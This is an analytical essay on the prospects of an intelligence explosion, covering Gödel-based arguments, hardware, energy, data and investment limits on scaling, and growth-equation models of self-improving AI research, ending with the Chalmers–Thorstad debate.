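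In books published in 1989 and 1994, the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematical insight is not computable. If he is right, no number of FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) still lists the argument among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer. *Learning in brain and machine* criticizes AI researchers for spending decades building logical models of the mind without appreciating what Gödel's theorem implies.

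The logician Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved the statement, the statement would be false, and the system could also prove that it was false, which would be a contradiction. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

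The argument about minds then has four steps:

1. Suppose that a program F can establish exactly the mathematical truths that human mathematicians can.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement, G.
3. Mathematicians can see that G is true.
4. F therefore does not match them after all, and neither does any other program.

The standard answer rejects step 3. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians would have to know that F, and therefore their own reasoning, is consistent. Nobody knows this, and brilliant people have been wrong about the consistency of their own systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his axioms led to a contradiction.

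The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, and that what matters is the set of truths they would accept after careful thought. But a program can correct mistakes too, and mathematicians would still have to know that the corrected set is consistent. They might also be unable to recognize F as a description of themselves, especially if it contained billions of numbers. Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or it can never solve some mathematical problems.

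AI systems can now do difficult mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved one of Paul Erdős's open problems more or less on their own. These results contradict the idea that finding an original proof always requires an ability that computers lack.

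Penrose's argument concerns truths that a given program can never establish. The proofs do not refute it, because they use ordinary axioms, and a computer with unlimited time could have found them by trying every possible proof. But AI systems could do most useful mathematics, and probably the mathematics of AI research, without having to recognize their own Gödel statements.

### Claims that AI has already reached human level

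If human-level AI already existed, all of these arguments against it would fail. An essay in *Nature* claims that it does, and calls the conclusion "straightforward", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that such claims rest on confusing high benchmark scores, which developers can often inflate, with the ability to cope flexibly with the real world.

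*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) predicts that AI will be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others, which makes its general ability hard to infer from test scores. A person who passes a difficult law exam can almost certainly follow a simple conversation about the law, but a machine may pass the exam and then make a mistake that no lawyer would make. For the same reason, a foolish mistake does not show that a machine is weak at everything else.

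A convincing conversation does not resolve the dispute either. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) reports that some people think language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, some accept that they passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others think they have not passed. An intelligence explosion does not depend on who is right, because a machine could be very unlike a person and still be good enough at AI research to build a better successor.

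## Can chips, electricity and money keep growing fast enough?

Even if an achievable amount of training compute is enough for human-level AI, developers still have to buy and power the chips and find training data. The training compute of the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year, which multiplies it by about a thousand in five years. Dettmers (2025) argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that this growth has only one or two years left because of the physical limits of chips.

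### Dettmers's argument that scaling is nearly over

Dettmers starts with the limits on moving data. A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can compute with them, and larger memories are slower because they lie further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of fetching data.

An H100, for example, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second but reads only about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to do about 300 operations on each byte it reads, compared with about 140 for the V100 of 2017. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the chip does roughly one operation per byte and is idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators get around this by serving hundreds of users at once, so the chip uses each number it fetches many times.

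Dettmers writes that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, peaked around 2018. He thinks later gains came from features that engineers can add only once. The clearest example is lower precision, since a chip that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 can process about twice as many. Manufacturers have since moved to 4 bits. Only two more halvings are possible, and Dettmers expects any further change to lose about as much as it gains.

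He combines this with a pattern he sees in many fields: equal steps of progress take exponentially more resources. Suppose each noticeable improvement in AI takes ten times more training compute. If chips become ten times cheaper between improvements, every improvement costs about the same. If chips stop getting cheaper, a developer who spent $1 billion on the last improvement must spend $10 billion on the next and $100 billion on the one after. Dettmers applies the same pattern to machines that improve themselves, and concludes that they would fill gaps in what AI can do without setting off runaway improvement.

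His title is stronger than this argument supports, partly because he counts physical work as part of AGI and thinks the data for training robots is too expensive to collect. He does consider current AI useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, should produce more than 90 percent of code and text. He added that an AI model had written over 95 percent of "Why AGI Will Not Happen".

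### Fu's reply and the evidence from 2026

In a December 2025 reply to Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the cloud company Together AI, argued that developers waste most of the capacity of their existing hardware. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often used about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and running the finished models often used less than 10 percent. Fu also pointed out that developers had trained existing models on older chips, so the results of the newest clusters were still to come.

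These gains are real but small compared with fourfold yearly growth. Raising the share of peak speed from 20 to 40 percent would double the useful computation. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that training with 4-bit numbers runs 1.9 times as fast as with 8-bit ones. Together, these would give a 3.8-fold gain, or about one year of growth. The two men still disagreed about hardware when they debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), but both thought agents had become useful for serious work.

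Price-performance has kept improving since around 2018, when Dettmers claims it peaked. A V100 cost about $10,000 and performed 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the end of 2024, costs $30,000 to $40,000 and performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ at the same precision. That is about five times as much per dollar after seven years, or 26 percent more each year, without any gain from lower precision. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 37 percent a year for AI chips. Dettmers is right that progress has slowed, because the average since 1990 is 68 percent a year, or one doubling every 16 months.

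He also considers the transformer close to the best design that physics allows. Yet Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that GPT-5.6's delay in handling a long text grows with the square of the text's length, while Claude 5's grows almost in proportion to the length. If the text were ten times as long, the delay would be about a hundred times as long for GPT-5.6 and about ten times as long for Claude 5. The difference may come from how the companies run their models, but they have evidently not all settled on one best solution.

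Dettmers's deadline, between December 2026 and December 2027, has not fully passed. So far, companies have had no trouble building larger machines. By Epoch AI's measure, the largest data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and the record has doubled every seven months. Companies plan a site equivalent to 3.7 million H100s for the start of 2028, somewhat less than the 5 million that the trend implies. They could still add a larger one, because the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New models also kept improving in 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

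### Epoch's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could technically keep growing fourfold each year. It considered electricity, chip production, data and latency (the unavoidable delay as signals travel through a network and between chips). It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about ten thousand times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would become the limit first, followed by chips.

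The forecast has held up so far. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023 gives about 5 × 10²⁶ by mid-2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. Continued growth at that rate would bring the figure to about 3 × 10²⁷ by autumn 2026. A cluster equivalent to a million H100s could do that much computation in 100 days at 35 percent of its peak speed, and the largest sites are now about that size. It is not publicly known whether any company has used a whole site for a single training run.

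Latency is the least important limit on training before 2030. Each training step uses the result of the last, and adding chips cannot make a step shorter than the time signals take to travel. Epoch AI estimated that this limits a training run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, which is at least 15 times its forecast for 2030.

### Chips and memory

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. This growth comes partly from more chips being sold and partly from better chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, than in the quarter before. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled because the newer ones were faster.

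If the supply of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest training run grows fourfold, that run takes a growing share of the world's chips. If it used 5 percent of them in 2026, it would need about a third by 2030 and all of them by 2033. Developers can delay this by training for longer, but they also need chips for experiments and for serving their users.

Memory may run short sooner. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire memory production for 2026. In December Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers, especially AI companies. New factories take years to build, but in the meantime AI developers can outbid makers of phones and home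 computers.

### Electricity

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of San Diego. Amazon built it for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures cover only the computing equipment; cooling and other losses add roughly 20 to 40 percent.

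The price of electricity is not the main obstacle. A site that draws 1.2 gigawatts all year uses about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $630 million at six cents each. New Carlisle's construction and equipment cost about $35 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, or almost $9 billion a year when spread over four years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total annual cost by only about 7 percent.

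Connecting to the grid is harder. The International Energy Agency reported in April 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, far longer than a data centre takes. It estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. Some companies avoid the wait by installing their own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis.

The agency expected the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That would raise average demand for all kinds of computing from 47 gigawatts to about 108. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expect the largest single training run in 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. A 16-gigawatt run would account for about a quarter of the agency's projected worldwide increase, and would need three times the roughly 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI had estimated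 for all AI data centres in the United States. Developers would probably have to spread such a run over several sites.

### Training data

Training text could run out before 2030. At the Chinchilla study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens a model needs grows with the square root of its training compute. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 40 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about 800 trillion. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. That is enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a size that fourfold annual growth would reach around 2028.

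*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, also predicts that natural text will run out at about that time. Developers could then rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with checkable answers instead of text. Running out of text would matter much less if this training created new abilities, but the essay cites signs that it mostly brings out abilities the model already has, in which case it will not replace the missing text.

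### Money

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), which gave a projection of $600–700 billion for 2026. After the companies reported their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their plans at about $725 billion. These totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

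Spending cannot keep growing by 80 percent a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from $700 billion to more than $4 trillion in 2029 and more than $7 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of the output of the United States. McKinsey estimates, according to Quartz, that data centres will need $5.2 trillion of investment in total by 2030, which is less than the spending in 2030 alone would be.

Investors may stop well before that. Dettmers warns that expensive data centres could quickly lose value if smaller models catch up. For programming, he says he prefers a model from Moonshot AI, a small Chinese developer, to a more expensive American one. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth in computing, investment, data and energy is feasible to the end of the decade. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons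 for a slowdown.

### When would a training run become too large?

A worked example shows how these limits interact. Training compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Suppose it grows fourfold a year because developers use 2.4 times as many chips, each chip is 1.4 times as fast, and runs last 1.2 times as long. Suppose also that a new chip costs as much and draws as much power as the one it replaces. The example starts with a one-gigawatt cluster that costs $35 billion.

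| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Length of run | Power (gigawatts) | Cost of cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 100 days | 1 | $35 billion |
| 2027 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 120 days | 2.4 | $84 billion |
| 2028 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 144 days | 5.8 | $200 billion |
| 2029 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 173 days | 14 | $480 billion |
| 2030 | 8 × 10²⁹ | 207 days | 33 | $1.2 trillion |

This split resembles recent history. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A cluster equivalent to a million H100s is about 140 times as fast, or 3.4-fold growth a year for four years. In the example, more and better chips also multiply the cluster's speed by 3.4 a year.

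In 2028 the run needs more than twice the power of the largest site now planned. It reaches Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2029, and its power demand passes Epoch AI's upper figure of 16 gigawatts in 2030. If no company can spend more than 1 percent of US output on one cluster, a limit of about $365 billion in 2029, the cluster becomes too expensive that year. A developer that rents the cluster only for the run, at a price that spreads the cost over four years, would stay below the limit until 2031.

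Dettmers's claim about chips makes little difference in this example. If chips stopped improving altogether, developers would need 3.3 times as many chips each year to keep up fourfold growth. The cluster would then cost about $390 billion in 2028 and draw 37 gigawatts in 2029, reaching both limits only one year earlier than if chips kept improving. Most of the growth comes from buying more chips, so how long the present pace can last depends more on money and electricity than on faster chips.

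### How far away are the physical limits?

Current chip technology also has a limit on its energy efficiency. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the best possible chip of the current type could do about 200 times as much computation per joule as the processors of the time, based on the minimum energy its transistors and wires must use. Efficiency improved by about 28 percent a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, chips would reach the limit about 21 years after the estimate, around 2044.

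A reader of Dettmers's essay objected that it ignored analog chips, which represent numbers as continuous electrical quantities and might be far more efficient than graphics processors. The brain is evidence that more efficient hardware is possible. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does about 35 times as much computation per joule as an H100. However, no analog chip has yet replaced graphics processors for training large models, and Landauer's limit would still apply to any machine that erases information.

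In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought estimated that better software, better chips and greater chip production could together raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. By a rough calculation, the 200-fold gain in chip efficiency would provide just over two of these. Capturing one percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which totals about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, would provide another five, since that is over 100,000 times the roughly 10 gigawatts that AI data centres worldwide used in about 2025. The remaining 13 or more are the most speculative, and would have to come from better software, new kinds of hardware or energy from space.

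Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later founded a company to study how the brain works, thinks a singularity is impossible because physical limits restrict how big and fast computers can become. He argued that self-improving machines would reach the same end point as ordinary progress, only somewhat sooner.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use a formal model of AI progress in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* to show that limits on power, cooling and memory speed can be enough to prevent AI ability from reaching infinity at a finite date. For example, if these limits cap the rate of improvement, ability can grow by no more than a fixed amount each year.

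But a technological singularity requires only change too fast for people to follow, not infinite growth. In Solomonoff's example, where speed follows 4/(4 − t), the curve passes one million about two minutes before it reaches infinity, so a ceiling at a million would hardly change the history leading up to it. The process would stop after 3.6 years if the ceiling were ten, before anything dramatic had happened. Hawkins would have to show that the ceiling is low, and neither the limits of present chips nor Davidson's estimate suggests this.

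Hawkins is right that ordinary progress might eventually reach the same point, but people would be far better able to follow that progress if it took two centuries than if it took five years.

### What happens when spending can no longer outgrow the economy?

Economic limits are much closer than physical ones. AI companies have paid for most of the recent growth in computing by spending a larger share of the world's income on it. Once that share stops rising, computing can grow only as fast as economic growth and improvements in chip price-performance allow. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly, measured in orders of magnitude. Instead of quadrupling each year, it would grow by about 40 to 60 percent. Matching the scaling of the six or so years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

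If progress toward human-level AI comes from more computation, forecasters should give it a higher chance of arriving in each year before about 2030 than in each year afterwards. A straight extrapolation from the past few years would miss this drop, just as the population formula missed the fall in birth rates.

The main reply is that algorithms can keep improving even if spending stops growing. Better algorithms have recently multiplied effective compute by about three each year. If that continued while actual computation grew by only 50 percent a year, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, compared with twelvefold now. A ten-thousandfold increase would then take about six years instead of less than four.

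This assumes that algorithmic progress does not depend on growing computing power. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need computing power, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain from algorithms appeared only in large models. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as the growth in computation, effective compute would only about double each year, and the ten-thousandfold increase would take about 13 years. AI systems that do research could keep algorithms improving for longer, unless the same shortage of chips limits their work.

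## Under what conditions would self-improving AI run away?

AI systems that do AI research would cause an intelligence explosion only if each improvement made the next one come sooner, and Good's argument does not show that this would happen. Even if machines could design their successors, the first redesign might take one year, the next two and the one after four, because the easy improvements come first. Economists and computer scientists have since turned the argument into equations that show when progress accelerates and when it fades.

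### From Good's argument to a growth equation

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045. In his example of a runaway, computing speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. This requires that every doubling take the same amount of engineering work and that engineers who think twice as fast finish that work in half the time. The history of Moore's law shows that the work per doubling has grown for real chips.

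Recent models allow for this by using an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves by the time the software is four times as efficient.

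With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, percentage growth therefore keeps slowing. Jones thought technology had grown exponentially only because the population had too. If AI systems did the research, better software would itself supply the extra researchers. The amount of labour would be the available computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Jones's equation then becomes

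dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

If C is fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Solomonoff's example has λ = 1 and β = 0, so every doubling takes half as long as the last.

Researchers often express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling the efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, so if r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles the workforce, and the next doubling of effort takes less time. Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, which also rises above 1 when λ exceeds β.

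Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before (2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87), and infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 years in total. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before.

| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | Years if λ − β = 0.2 | Years if λ = β | Years if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
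| 5 | 32-fold | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| 40 | About 10¹²-fold | 7.7 | 40 | 1,715 |

The three cases differ by less than three years after five doublings and by centuries after forty. Progress that slows over time can still be fast at first, since even in the last column AI becomes a thousand times as efficient within 20 years.

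The ratio r shows whether progress accelerates but not how sharply. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, r is 1.33 and the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. Halving both values leaves r unchanged, but reaching infinity then takes 14.9 years.

In this model, AI systems do more and more work, but each stays as intelligent as before. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as roughly a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

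### When more researchers cannot replace more chips

A laboratory with a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments would have far more ideas than it could test. How much this slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If computing becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more labour for each unit of computing.

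A bakery with one oven has a low elasticity of substitution between bakers and ovens, because a hundredth baker adds almost no bread. The elasticity for AI research would be high if good researchers could make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them better or predicting their results.

Economists often combine two inputs with the formula

research = [½ L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ C^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

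The next table shows how much research this gives when labour grows but computing stays at its original level.

| Labour | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, an unlimited number of AI researchers would produce only twice as much as the original team. The software would then improve ever more slowly, as it does with a fixed human staff, even if λ were greater than β. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase in labour gives only ten times as much research, so λ must be more than twice β for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates for AI research range from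 no substitution to easy substitution.

Better software might raise the ceiling by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments, the supply of computing has in effect doubled. However, this helps only with experiments that researchers can run on small models, and some algorithmic gains appear only in large ones.

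### Why more copies may not be enough

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if the equation were right, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the same assumption, developers could make up for any weakness in an AI system by running more copies of it.

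Tadepalli instead models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work a unit of computing does on those tasks. The model includes only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing their experiments need.

Greater efficiency alone cannot sustain an explosion, because people still have to do the tasks AI cannot do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI can do 90 percent of them, even unlimited computing raises research output to at most 100 times what the human staff would produce alone. At 99 percent, the limit is 10,000 times. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, the limit is 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent.

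Greater capability alone is not enough for a runaway either. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of another 4,000, it can never do more research than 5,000 people would, however many tasks AI can do, because new abilities only spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

Suppose that each 1 percent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. An explosion then requires both

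λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives one r for efficiency and another for capability. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both are above 1, so fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

An explosion could start while people still do some of the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still run away if the share they do shrinks fast enough. The model is less suited to AI that chooses research directions better than any person, because better choices enter the model only as greater efficiency at an existing task.

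### Why the length of each cycle matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system cannot help with research until its developers have designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. In August 2026 he showed that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

If dA/dt = A², with time in years and a starting value of 2, A reaches infinity after six months. If improvement instead comes in yearly steps, each of which adds A² to A, the value rises from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after five years, about 10¹³. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date, because only finitely many steps come before it and each adds a finite amount. The same is true whenever the time between steps has a fixed minimum, whether a year or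 a second.

If cycles take 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly. The first million take only about 14 years, but the total still grows without limit. If the cycles shrink fast enough, adding 1 to A each time makes it infinite in a finite time, but if they shrink too slowly, no finite gain per cycle is enough. Moravec had found the same threshold for machines that design faster machines. Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time if the nth is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

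Li and colleagues reached a similar result in October 2026 with a model in which each improvement helps research only after a fixed delay. Any such delay prevents infinite growth. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, an AI system that had become 100 times as efficient would be about 10,000 times as efficient six months later, and 100 million times after a year.

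Generation times probably have a minimum. Ord notes that AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. He expects the fastest cycles to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. Forethought suggests that developers could use efficiency gains to keep shortening training runs, but Ord expects these gains to reach a limit too.

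A minimum cycle length would keep efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth could still be fast. Suppose each cycle doubles the efficiency of AI, the first takes a year, and each later cycle takes 10 percent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. After 24 cycles, or about nine years, AI is 17 million times as efficient and the cycles reach their minimum length. Growth is then exponential, with efficiency doubling every month and rising about 4,000-fold a year until some other limit stops it. People could not follow change that fast, so this could still be a technological singularity.

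Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. If AI made all research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### How uncertain would the date be, and when would anyone notice?

Jones's equation gives a single date for reaching infinity, as if improvements arrived on schedule. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, with shorter average waits as AI improves. The condition for a runaway is still r above 1, but the date becomes uncertain. The table shows an example in which efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months and λ − β is 0.39. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

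| Effect of each improvement on efficiency | Average time until infinity | Range with 90% probability | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time left on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | 130 | 10.1 months |
| Adds 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 30 | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 9 | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 5 | 0.3 months |

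The date of a runaway is fairly predictable when progress comes from many small improvements, because they average out and an observer can tell early that progress is accelerating. When it depends on a few large breakthroughs, the date is uncertain and there is little warning. Forecast errors shrink only in proportion to the time left. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the typical error is always about 37 percent of the expected wait, which is more than four months when a year remains and 11 days when a month remains.

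The detection figures are for an ideal observer who sees every improvement when it happens and knows both the initial pace and exactly how much acceleration to test for. The observer accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 5 percent chance of missing a real acceleration. Outsiders mostly see finished models, which may each combine hundreds of improvements, so they would probably notice the acceleration later.

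Not knowing r adds much more uncertainty. Li and colleagues took a published range of about 0.7 to 2.1 and considered only the cases above 1, in which a runaway is certain. The median wait was 17 months, but there was a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. Values of r barely above 1 give such long waits that the average wait is infinite.

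Developers could also prevent the runaway by moving AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share would only delay it, so the share would have to keep rising. To keep growth no faster than exponential in the example, developers would have to move 47 percent of the researchers once AI was ten times as efficient as at the start, and 85 percent once it was a thousand times as efficient.

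Jafari and colleagues propose a simpler test for a runaway, checking whether a 1 percent rise in AI ability goes with a rise of more than 1 percent in the rate of improvement. Ord regards such measurements as useful but limited evidence, because infinite growth depends on the entire future curve. Returns could be high now and fall later, or the reverse. He also suggests tracking how fast generation times are shrinking and requiring leading companies to report theirs.

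Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system's success rate rises from 99 to 99.99 percent, the average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 10,000. At 100 percent, this average is infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has a similar weakness.

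### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

Philosophers have debated the same question mostly without equations. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers argued roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI that is at least as intelligent as they are.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

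Each step assumes that no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle prevents it. By "soon" Chalmers meant within decades. He supported step 2 by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving to produce more intelligent systems, such as programming. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot keep improving that method to produce ever more intelligent children.

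For step 3, Chalmers relied on the "proportionality thesis" that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as intelligent as the original designers. If each gain is only half as large as the last (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), infinitely many generations add only about 21 percent in total.

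Chalmers thought the thesis was, if anything, too cautious, because small differences in ability between people can have large effects. For example, Turing helped invent the computer, and an average person would have designed nothing comparable. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that early gains do not show that growth will continue. Even if the comparison with Turing supports the thesis for the first few generations, Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for many more.

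In Jones's equation, equal percentage gains take equal times only if λ and β are exactly equal, which would be a coincidence. If λ is smaller, the thesis fails, but step 3 may still be true. In the earlier example with λ − β at −0.2, a thousandfold gain takes 20 years, which is soon by Chalmers's standard, though a millionfold gain takes a century. An intelligence explosion requires more than the thesis. Gains of 10 percent in cycles of equal length produce exponential growth, and the growth rate rises only if the percentage gains get larger or the cycles get shorter.

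Several of Thorstad's objections correspond to parts of these models. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, which β measures, but this prevents acceleration only if β is at least as large as λ. He also argues that a single bottleneck could hold up the whole process, which is most convincing if the elasticity of substitution is low. The physical limits he cites mean that growth must end, but not that it will end early.

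Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear performance gains in fields such as chess. Ord's analysis suggests the reply that chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the rating scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow 1.8-fold every year. Nobody has shown which kind of scale is right for intelligence. The lack of an established scale is also a problem for Chalmers, because "10 percent more intelligent" has no clear meaning without one.

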